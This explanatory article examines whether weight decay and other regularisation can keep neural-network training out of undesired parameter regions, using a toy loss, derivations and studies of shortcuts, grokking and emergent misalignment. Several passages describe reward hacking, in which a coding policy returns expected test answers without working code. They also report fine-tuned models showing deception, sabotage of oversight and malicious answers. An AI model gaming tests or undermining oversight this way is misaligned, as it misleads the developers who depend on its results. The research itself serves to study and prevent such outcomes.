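# Can regularisation keep training out of undesired regions of parameter space?

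## Loss, attractors and undesired regions: the basic concepts

Regularisation is anything developers add to training to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data about as well. Its textbook purpose is to limit overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. But a model can do well on new examples of the same kind and still behave in ways its developers never intended. It may rely on an accidental cue in the data, collect reward without doing the task, or give malicious answers on subjects far from its training data. Whether regularisation can prevent such outcomes depends on how training moves the model's weights and on what makes some sets of weights undesirable.

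### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. If it has d weights, each complete setting of them is a point in a d-dimensional parameter space. Training follows a path through this space, guided by the loss L(w), a number that measures how badly the model with weights w does on the training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next.

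Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient ∇L(w), which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Most programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the actual path jitters. Movement stops where the gradient is zero. Such a point is a minimum if every small move away from it raises the loss.

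The terms "attractor" and "basin" come from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is a set of points where training settles and to which it returns after a slight disturbance. Its basin is the set of starting points from which training reaches it.

### A loss with two minima

A model with a single weight is enough to show all of this. Let its loss be

L(w) = ¼(w − 1)²(w − 3)²

with the gradient (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3). The gradient is zero at three places. At w = 1 and w = 3 the loss is 0, and both points are minima. At w = 2 the loss is ¼, and this point is a ridge: a weight placed exactly there would stay, but the smallest nudge sends it down one side or the other. Call 1 the good solution and 3 the bad one. Nothing in L justifies the labels. The two minima have the same loss and the same curvature (the second derivative is 2 at both), so the difference between them has to come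 from outside the training loss, from what the model does once people use it.

With η = 0.1, two runs that start close together on either side of the ridge end far apart:

| Step | Start at 1.9 | Start at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 2.57 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 2.89 |
| 40 | 1.01 | 2.99 |

Both runs use the same data, loss and learning rate, so the starting point alone decides the outcome. With small steps, the basin of the good solution is everything below w = 2 and the basin of the bad one is everything above it. With large steps, a run can leave the basin it starts in. At w = 6 the gradient is 60, so a single step with η = 0.1 moves the weight past both minima to 0, and the run then ends at 1.

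### Regions of weights and kinds of behaviour

In the example, each behaviour corresponds to one point. In real networks, many points can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to the weights that make this possible. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives a different point in parameter space but the same outputs, so ten interchangeable neurons can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing what the model computes. Rescaling can also preserve the outputs. If a neuron uses the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same, though the weights may become much larger.

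An undesired region is best defined by behaviour, as the set of all weight settings that make the model behave in a way the developer does not want, whatever their training loss. This set can consist of many scattered pieces and need not have a simple shape.

Distance is a poor guide to it as well. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They established with 99% confidence that, at a noise scale of 0.01, more than 90% of random directions leave its score on a safety benchmark intact. A direction that they had optimised to do the most damage, by contrast, destroyed every capability they tested after a short move. (They use "basin" for the zone of unchanged scores. That is a different thing from a basin of attraction, since it implies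 nothing about where training would carry the weights.)

Models can also reach the same low loss by different means. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with a small added box whose position gave away the correct label. When they randomised the box's position, these classifiers became much less accurate, while classifiers trained without boxes did as well as before. On the straight line between the weights of the two kinds of model, the loss rose to a barrier, like the ridge at w = 2. But the researchers easily found curved paths around the barrier along which the loss stayed low. The running example has only one dimension, so its ridge separates the two solutions completely. In a space with millions of dimensions there may be a way round, so the example may overstate how isolated good and bad solutions are from each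 other.

The closest real counterpart to the example is a study called *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). It compared many copies of BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a narrower task) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did similarly well on ordinary test data, but on sentence pairs designed to expose crude rules they split into two clusters, with a barrier of higher loss between them. One cluster behaved as if word order did not matter, so that "the dog scared the cat" would imply "the dog was scared by the cat". Only the random seed differed between runs, but it set both the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. Unlike in the example, then, the split cannot be attributed to the starting point alone.

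### Three kinds of undesired outcome

A *shortcut solution* is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy example in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers controlled for position. They point out that the training data gave no way to infer which rule was intended. The loss in the running example has the same defect.

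Reinforcement learning can produce a *policy that exploits its proxy reward*. A policy is the model's rule for choosing outputs. The training program scores these outputs and adjusts the weights to raise the expected score. What the developer wants is often hard to measure, so the program uses a proxy reward instead. For example, a developer who wants working software might reward a coding model for each automatic test its program passes. A policy that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers gets full reward without producing working software. Training a model to cheat in this way may also affect its behaviour outside the task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, although it scored 0% on the paper's main test for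 misalignment. Whether a model counts as inside an undesired region therefore depends partly on which tests the developer runs.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. In the study that named it, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6% on 48 that it had registered in advance. The gap suggests that such rates depend heavily on the questions used. In the original study, presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect. Nadaf did not reproduce that contrast in a smaller model, where 1.8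 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

A version of the open model Qwen-Coder-32B fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time, which makes the misalignment hard to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and obtained models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. They also produced misalignment by changing very little of the network. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. With a rank-1 addition to a single matrix in one of 48 layers, they still measured between 9.5 and 21.5% misaligned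 answers, depending on the dataset.

Researchers disagree about how broad the misalignment is. Wang and colleagues trace it to internal features that correspond to malicious characters, which fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's whole character changes. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that questions drew less harmful answers the further they were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation (average rank correlation −0.73). Rewriting the same content in another format, advice as code or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If they are right, the boundary of the undesired region is a threshold that somebody has to choose on a continuous scale.

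It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment has a good minimum next to the bad one, as the running example does. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell, and searched for a run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They found none, and misalignment generally grew as the training loss fell. The search covered one model and one dataset, and other changes to training might succeed where learning-rate schedules did not. But the result is consistent with the fine-tuning data being harmful, since a model that fits such data well has already learned some harmful behaviour.

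### Entry, exit and the resting point

People may mean any of three things when they say a method "keeps a model out of" an undesired region, and a method can do well in one sense and badly in another.

*Can the method prevent entry?* In the example, preventing entry means keeping the weight below 2, or pushing it there before it has moved far towards 3. At w = 2.1 the loss pulls the weight towards 3 with a slope of only 0.099. A steady push towards smaller w that is slightly stronger than this moves the weight to the good side.

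*Can the method bring a model back out?* From w = 3 the same push is too weak, because it has to exceed the slope that holds the weight in the bad basin, which reaches 0.385 at about w = 2.58. Real cases differ widely. On a second task, paraphrase recognition, Juneja and colleagues found that models deep inside the cluster with the crude rule only moved further into it with more training. Lubana and colleagues showed that a model can still rely on a shortcut after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Emergent misalignment looks much easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, though on a wider set of tests some unwanted behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

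A method may shift the point where training settles without moving it out of the bad basin. For example, a weak push on a weight that would otherwise settle at 3 might make it settle at 2.9. The smaller weight and slightly higher training loss are measurable effects, but the model may behave just as before, and only a test of behaviour can show whether it does.

The methods themselves come in a few basic forms. A *penalty* adds a cost to the loss, so that training minimises

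L(w) + λR(w)

where R measures whatever the developer wants less of and the coefficient λ ≥ 0 sets its price. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which for plain gradient descent amounts to the penalty R(w) = ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights; in the example it favours the good solution, though only because 1 happens to lie nearer to zero than 3. An anchored penalty makes R the distance from a trusted reference model, in weights, internal activations or outputs. A *constraint* sets a limit in place of a price: minimise L(w) subject to R(w) ≤ c. Training can exceed any value of R under a penalty if the loss falls enough in return, and under a constraint that holds it cannot exceed c at all. *Early stopping* ends training, or keeps an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), before the training loss has stopped falling, which helps only if the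 unwanted behaviour arrives later than the wanted one.

In a penalty or a constraint, R must be computable at every training step, as the size of the weights is. The undesired region is defined by the model's behaviour, which is much harder to compute, so regularisation protects against it only to the extent that high R correlates with bad behaviour.

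## How weight decay limits the movement of the weights

Weight decay is the most familiar of these penalties, and developers have used it to train many models, including GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama. It depends only on the size of the weights, so it can keep training out of an undesired region only if the weights there are larger than those of good solutions, or if shrinking the weights changes the path of training so that it avoids the region.

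### One step with decay

With weight decay, a step of gradient descent becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

where g is the gradient of the training loss. Written as w − η(g + λw), the same update is gradient descent on the penalised loss L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², because λw is the gradient of the added term.

This equivalence fails for optimisers that rescale the gradient before using it (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*). Adam, for example, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, avoids this by shrinking all weights by the same fraction in a separate operation.

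In the running example, weight decay with λ = 0.1 moves the ridge from w = 2 to about 2.24. The run that started at 2.1 and ended at the bad solution now ends near the good one, at 0.96. But a run that has already reached 3 moves back only to 2.81 and stays there. The bad minimum disappears when λ exceeds about 0.15.

### The bound on the norm

Suppose that the norm of the gradient never exceeds G, and that ηλ is below 1. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so after one step

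‖w_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖w‖ + ηG

and after t steps

‖w_t‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^t ‖w_0‖ + ηG[1 + (1 − ηλ) + (1 − ηλ)² + …]

The first term fades to zero. The series in brackets adds up to at most 1/(ηλ), so the second term is at most G/λ, and in the long run the weights lie within a ball of radius G/λ around zero. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) uses the same two steps to prove a bound for an optimiser whose updates have a fixed size. The limit is G/λ because, at that radius, decay shortens the weights by ηλ × G/λ = ηG per step, which is the most that a gradient can add. A run inside the ball therefore cannot leave it.

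The argument holds regardless of the shape of the loss or the direction of the updates. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove the result for updates of size at most 1, where the radius is 1/λ. They also show that AdamW implicitly constrains the size of each weight.

It does need a value for G, and a loss may not supply one. In the running example the gradient grows without limit as w increases. Many training programs cap the norm of the gradient, which settles the matter. Without a cap, another argument works if the steps are small enough that the penalised loss never rises. Since L itself cannot be negative, (λ/2)‖w_t‖² can then never exceed the penalised loss at the start, and so

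‖w_t‖² ≤ ‖w_0‖² + 2L(w_0)/λ

*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) contains a lemma of this type, in which the radius depends on the initial weights and initial loss.

Either bound excludes an undesired region only if the whole region lies outside the ball. With λ = 0.1 and the gradient capped at 1, the radius is 10, and both solutions of the running example are well inside the ball.

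### How long decay takes

If the training loss has zero gradient with respect to a weight, decay alone shrinks the weight to a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t of its original value after t steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This fraction is close to e^(−ηλt), so about 37% of the weight is left after 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this takes about 33,000 steps.

A short fine-tuning run is a very different case. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.01, the time scale is a million steps, and a run of 43 steps shrinks the weights by about 0.004%. The gradient can do much more in that time. Adam can move each weight by roughly η per step, so 43 steps could change a weight of 0.05 by 0.0043, about 2,000 times as much as decay removes. Nor does a change in behaviour need many steps: the misaligned GPT-4o model discussed earlier was almost free of misaligned answers after 35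 steps of training on secure code. At such settings, decay is no obstacle to a short run that leads into an undesired region. (With LoRA, decay shrinks the low-rank addition and so pulls towards the original model instead of towards zero, but it does so just as slowly.)

In long runs, the effect of decay on a weight depends on how sharply the training loss rises when the weight moves. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay*, derived this for a loss that is quadratic around its minimum. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the weight settles at h/(h + λ) of the value it would reach without decay, after on the order of 1/(η(h + λ)) steps. With λ = 0.1, a curvature of 2 leaves 95% of the value, which predicts 2.86 for the bad solution in the running example, close to the true 2.81. A curvature of 0.001 leaves only 1%. On this approximation, decay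 mainly shrinks the weights in directions that hardly affect the training loss. An unwanted behaviour therefore survives if the training data strongly support it, and a wanted behaviour that the data leave almost undetermined may fade.

Xie and colleagues also found that image classifiers needed less decay the longer they trained. Their network did best with λ of about 0.0005 when it trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). When they lengthened training in proportion to 1/λ, the error on new images fell steadily as λ approached zero. They conclude that decay helps by speeding up training in the flat directions but does harm by changing where the weights settle.

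### Smaller weights, same function

Even when decay has had time to act, smaller weights may not change the network's behaviour. Rescaling ReLU neurons, as described earlier, can make the penalty much smaller without changing any output. If a neuron's incoming weights have norm 10 and its outgoing weights norm 0.1, rescaling both sets to norm 1 cuts its contribution to the squared norm from 100.01 to 2. Shrinking all the weights together changes the outputs, but often not the decisions. For example, halving every weight in a ten-layer ReLU classifier with no constant terms divides its scores by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This makes the classifier less confident, but the same class still has the highest score.

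Most modern networks also have normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the values passing through them to a standard mean and spread. If the weights before such a layer double, the values entering it double, and the layer cancels the change. The network can therefore compute the same functions with arbitrarily small weights before the layer, so a penalty on the norm of these weights cannot favour simpler functions, as van Laarhoven showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017).

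Decay does, however, change how fast these weights learn. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, because a movement must be twice as long to change the network's function by the same amount. A movement of a given length is also half as large relative to the weights. Gradient descent therefore has an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², so halving the weights quadruples it. Adam's updates depend little on the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is roughly η/‖w‖. Without decay, the weights can keep growing, which gradually brings learning to a halt.

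In experiments with a small image classifier, van Laarhoven found roughly the same test error for all combinations of η and λ that gave the same effective learning rate. When he reset the norm of the weights to 1 after every update, the choice of λ made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. Weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer network from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Every layer except the last was normalised, so a smaller norm could restrict the function only in the last layer. Yet decay on that layer had little effect, and decay on the other layers accounted for most of the gain. They then trained a network without decay but, after each epoch, rescaled its layers to match their norms at the same point in the run with decay. Each rescaling changed only the effective learning rate,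 not the network's predictions, yet the procedure closed almost the entire gap in accuracy.

The norm eventually settles where growth and decay cancel out. In a normalised layer the gradient is at right angles to the weights, because moving along the weights only changes their scale. By Pythagoras, each gradient step then makes the weights longer. *MuonGS* (2026), a paper on an optimiser for pretraining language models, proves that with such right-angled updates of limited size and no decay, the norm grows at most like the square root of the number of steps. Decay removes a fixed fraction per step. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate where the two balance under AdamW. For a vector of C weights, the expected squared norm changes at each step according to

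‖w‖² ← (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²C

and it stops changing at about ηC/(2λ). A typical weight then has size √(η/2λ), which is about 0.04 for η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1. The worst-case bound for the same λ is 10, roughly 250 times as large, because it assumes that every update pushes outwards.

At this equilibrium the weights keep rotating. Kosson and colleagues predict an angle per step of √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), where β₁ sets how long AdamW averages over past gradients. With the values above and β₁ = 0.9, this is about 0.1 degrees, and stronger decay makes it larger. The calculation treats training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradient. This is a drastic simplification, but the predictions matched the networks the researchers trained. In the same random-walk model, the overlap with the original direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), so after one time scale, about 33,000 steps, the weight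 vector points about 68 degrees from where it started. In normalised layers, where only the direction of the weights affects what the network does, decay therefore limits how far the weights can get from zero but makes their direction change faster.

Sometimes the faster movement disrupts training. *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) describes networks with normalisation and weight decay that train in repeated phases. In the second half of a phase, the angle between successive weight vectors grows.

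### Vision networks and language models

The argument from normalisation does not fully apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they are only partly insensitive to the scale of their weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore studied both image classifiers and a language model in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023 preprint, published at NeurIPS 2024). According to the paper's abstract, weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing the course of training.

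The image classifiers passed over their data many times, which makes overfitting a danger. With weight decay, they still fit the training data perfectly, but their error on new images was lower. To find out whether the smaller norm was responsible, the researchers compared runs with the same λ but different initial learning rates. Some runs began with a large learning rate and others with a small one, and all finished with the same small rate. The runs ended with the same training loss and norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. So the penalised loss, which training minimised, did not determine how well the model generalised.

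The researchers attribute the difference to noise, meaning the random variation between batches. A classifier that already gets every training example right can lower its loss further by growing its weights, which makes its predictions more confident. As the loss approaches zero, so does the noise. Weight decay keeps the weights from growing this way, and with a large learning rate the loss stays at a level where the noise persists. The researchers conjecture that this noise drives training towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. In support, they found that combinations of learning rate η and decay strength λ with the same product ηλ gave similar sensitivity and test error. On one dataset, the best results came at a product of about 0.005.

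The language model was GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps on web text. Language models usually see most of their data only once, and this one did about as well on new text as on training text, even without decay, so there was no overfitting to prevent. Decay still lowered the final training loss. D'Angelo and colleagues then trained the model without decay but adjusted the learning rate at each step to match η/‖w‖ from the run with decay, and the loss followed the same curve. This worked only with 32-bit numbers; in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that uses less memory and runs faster, the matched runs diverged halfway through. In another setting, with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, every bfloat16 run without decay diverged, while the runs with decay remained stable.

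The word "never" is stronger than these experiments support. The paper's conclusion uses "seldom" instead, and the authors acknowledge that they did no truly large-scale experiments. Some other results also fit poorly with "never". Zhang and colleagues found that for K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of curvature, weight decay acts approximately as a penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to the inputs, which is a property of the function itself. In a network without normalisation, weight decay raised K-FAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 89.8%. Grokking, in which a network suddenly moves from memorising to generalising long after its training loss is low, may be another exception.

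The finding about equal norms matters more for keeping models out of undesired regions than the choice between "never" and "seldom". If solutions with the same norm and training loss can differ in how well they classify ordinary test images, the penalty doesn't guarantee that they agree on subtler matters, such as whether they rely on a shortcut. Decay can still influence which solution training finds, but it does so through noise and step size, which can't be aimed at a particular behaviour.

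### Curvature and the edge of stability

Weight decay also affects the curvature of the loss where training settles. The sharpness S of the loss at a point is its curvature in the direction in which it curves most. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum by more with each step and cannot settle there. In practice, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

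The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the sharpness of the training loss should settle at 2/η − λ, only slightly lower than before. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that it can settle much lower. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 200 neurons and a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs. Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both. In the convolutional network, the sharpness still reached the usual threshold, but its oscillations there died down faster. In the MLP, with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80 instead of the predicted 99.98. Repeating the run with six random seeds gave consistent results.

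Their explanation turns on the direction in which decay moves the weights, which is straight towards zero. If the sharpness S falls along that line, decay works against its rise. They derive a threshold beyond which this opposing effect wins:

λ(w · ∇S) > α + λ²

where α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly the training loss drives the sharpness up. The MLP crossed this threshold before its sharpness reached 2/η, and the convolutional network did not. The researchers leave open why the two architectures differ.

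Decay lowered the curvature but left training in the unstable regime, even though a sharpness of 80 is well below the limit for this learning rate. From about step 7,000, when the sharpness levelled off, the loss rose on many individual steps while falling on average, as it does at the edge of stability. The experiments used small networks and computed each gradient from the whole training set. Saether and colleagues note that the theory behind their model does not yet cover training on random batches, which is how developers train large models.

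Bad solutions need not be sharper than good ones, so lowering the sharpness may not help to avoid an undesired region. In the running example, the two minima are equally sharp, so every learning rate that allows a run to settle at 1 also allows it to settle at 3.

### Effects that outlast the decay

Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, show that in some models weight decay still affects how training proceeds after it is switched off. The simplest case is a coefficient x that is the product of two weights, x = mv. LoRA has this form on a larger scale, since the update it adds to the original weights is a product of two matrices.

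Let D = m² − v². With very small steps and no decay, gradient descent changes m and v but not D. Decay multiplies D by e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The coefficient x responds to the slope of the loss at speed m² + v² = √(D² + 4x²). When D = 1, a coefficient near 0 responds at speed 1 and a coefficient of 1 at speed 2.2. Once decay has reduced D to 0.01, the speeds are 0.01 and 2. Small coefficients now move far more slowly than large ones, so training tends towards solutions with a few large coefficients and many close to zero. If the developer then sets λ to 0, D stays at 0.01 and the tendency remains.

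Jacobs and colleagues proved a general version of this result for several families of models, assuming infinitely small steps, and tested it in practice. When the task was to reconstruct a sparse matrix (one with mostly zero entries) from measurements, training recovered the matrix after they turned decay off. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA for 500 steps, turning decay off at step 200, and an image model for 300 epochs, turning it off at epoch 150. These models don't strictly meet the theory's assumptions, but for a while after the switch their weight matrices stayed closer to low rank than further training without a penalty would suggest. The image model was also more than one percentage point more accurate than models of similar sparsity trained under constant decay.

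These experiments switched weight decay off within a single run. If the effect also carries over from one run to the next, decay during pretraining could push a later fine-tuning run towards sparse or low-rank solutions, even when that run is far too short for its own decay to have an effect. A shortcut that relies on a single cue in the data may well be sparse or low-rank.

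## Which solutions weight decay favours

If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller norm has the lower penalised loss L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². Weight decay therefore makes training less likely to reach an undesired solution if that solution needs larger weights than a good one, and more likely to reach it if it needs smaller weights.

### The running example with decay

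The penalty adds λ/2 to the loss at the good solution, w = 1, and 9λ/2 at the bad one, w = 3. Gradient descent on the penalised loss stops where

(w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3) + λw = 0

and the solutions of this equation shift as λ grows:

| λ | Good minimum | Ridge | Bad minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 2.11 | 2.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 2.24 | 2.81 |
| 0.15 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
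| 0.20 | 0.92 | none | none |

The ridge moves towards the bad minimum, which widens the basin of the good one. With λ = 0.1, a run that starts at 2.2 ends at the good minimum, but one that starts at 2.4 still ends at the bad one. With λ = 0.15, both end at the good minimum. The bad minimum disappears at λ ≈ 0.151, when it meets the ridge near w = 2.53. The good minimum is then at about 0.94.

Decay also changes how hard it is to leave each basin. Without it, the ridge is 0.25 higher than either minimum. With λ = 0.1, the ridge is only 0.05 higher than the bad minimum but 0.43 higher than the good one, so gradient noise would move runs from the bad minimum to the good one far more often than back.

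If the developer instead wants the behaviour at 3, the numbers stay the same, but a run that starts at 2.2 now ends at the unwanted solution, whereas without decay it would have reached the wanted one. Above λ ≈ 0.151 the wanted solution no longer exists, so no starting point leads to it and raising λ further cannot help. To know whether decay will help, a developer would have to know which of the two solutions has the larger norm, which they can't tell from the training loss.

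### Grokking

Grokking, a late jump from memorising to generalising, is the clearest case where weight decay helps. If memorising is the bad solution, weight decay can move training out of it. Researchers often study grokking in modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97. The training set contained 40% of the 9,409 possible sums, with learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴. After a million steps, the network got every training example right but was still close to chance on the remaining sums. Its accuracy on those jumped to 100% after roughly ten million steps. The time scale of decay, 1/(ηλ), is five million steps at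 these settings. Stronger decay made the jump happen earlier, but beyond a fairly small value of λ the network eventually failed to fit even the training data. Larger initial weights delayed the jump.

The researchers also proved that such a jump must occur in a class of networks where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, for some fixed k. These networks can produce the same classifications at any norm, so comparing norms makes sense only between solutions that reach the same output. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f(w; x) for the network's score on input x, the cheapest solution is the answer to

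minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(w; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The proof starts from large weights αw̄, where w̄ is a fixed vector that gives zero output and α is a large number. When the weights are this large, a tiny change in their direction changes the output a great deal. The network can therefore fit the training data while its weights point almost exactly where they did at the start. During this phase it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which may fit the data without generalising. Meanwhile decay shrinks the weights, so that after time t (the number of steps times the learning rate)

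w(t) ≈ αe^(−λt) w̄.

Once the factor αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, a tiny change of direction no longer suffices, and the weights have to reorganise. This happens at

t ≈ (1/λ) log α

which is (log α)/(ηλ) steps. For large α the change is abrupt compared with the wait: the network still behaves like the linear model slightly before this time, and slightly after it the direction of the weights meets the first-order conditions for a solution of the minimum-norm problem. Halving λ doubles the wait, while doubling α adds only 0.69/λ.

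A solution that meets the first-order conditions may not have the smallest norm, because other points can meet them too. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. An experiment by Lyu and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula. They trained a model to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, and its error on the others dropped after about a million steps. The formula gives 230,000 steps for the drop, which is too low by a factor of about four but close for a result about the limit of very large α.

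The same paper contains a case in which decay destroys the good solution. The model is a simple network with the score

f(x) = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ

so the coefficient of input k is aₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². The cheapest way to produce aₖ is to set either uₖ or vₖ to zero, at a cost in squared norm of |aₖ|. Decay on u and v therefore acts as a penalty on Σ|aₖ|, which favours solutions that use few inputs. The early phase of training favours a small Σaₖ² instead, which spreads the coefficients over many inputs.

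When the correct label depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, the network grokked, and its test accuracy rose from poor to 100% with 256 training examples. Lyu and colleagues then built a dataset suited to the early solution, with 32 training examples from two classes separated by a wide gap along a random direction. This time the network started with 100% test accuracy, and longer training lowered it to nearly 50%, no better than chance. They call this "misgrokking". It is the running example with the labels swapped, and a developer who trained longer in the hope of grokking would have made the model useless.

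### When memorising becomes cheaper

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the same jump in terms of circuits, the mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs. Suppose one circuit memorises the training examples and another computes the general rule. The training loss keeps falling as the scores for the correct answers grow, so it pushes the weights of both circuits up, while decay pushes them down. The loss strengthens a circuit more, and decay weakens it less, if the circuit is more *efficient*, meaning that it produces higher scores for the same norm. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches to the general rule later.

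A simulation tested whether these ingredients suffice, using two fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths. Both gave the right answers on the training data, but one was confidently wrong elsewhere. The wrong table was set to learn faster. When the right table needed a norm of 1 and the wrong one a norm of 2, the right table eventually replaced the wrong one. When the right table needed a norm of 4 instead, it never grew, and the test loss stayed high throughout the run.

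Which circuit needs a smaller weight norm depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so its norm should grow with the dataset, whereas a general rule already covers new examples. Experiments with small transformers on addition modulo 113 confirmed this. The memorising networks were trained on random labels, which have no rule to learn, and the generalising networks were trained on large datasets. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every dataset size.

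There is therefore a critical dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than learning the rule. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, and they found that it does. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on the training examples stayed perfect. They call this *ungrokking*. The smaller dataset contained no errors, and the network had answered every example in it correctly before the second phase. They observed the same loss on a range of other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

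The strength of the decay, λ, made almost no difference to the final accuracy in modular addition. This agrees with the theory, in which λ affects how long the change takes but not which circuit is more efficient. When the bad solution is the more efficient one, weakening the decay without removing it only delays that solution.

The starting point still matters. Networks that had learned the rule first kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification. Training history seems to partly protect the good solution, as the ridge does in the running example, but with few enough examples the network still loses the rule.

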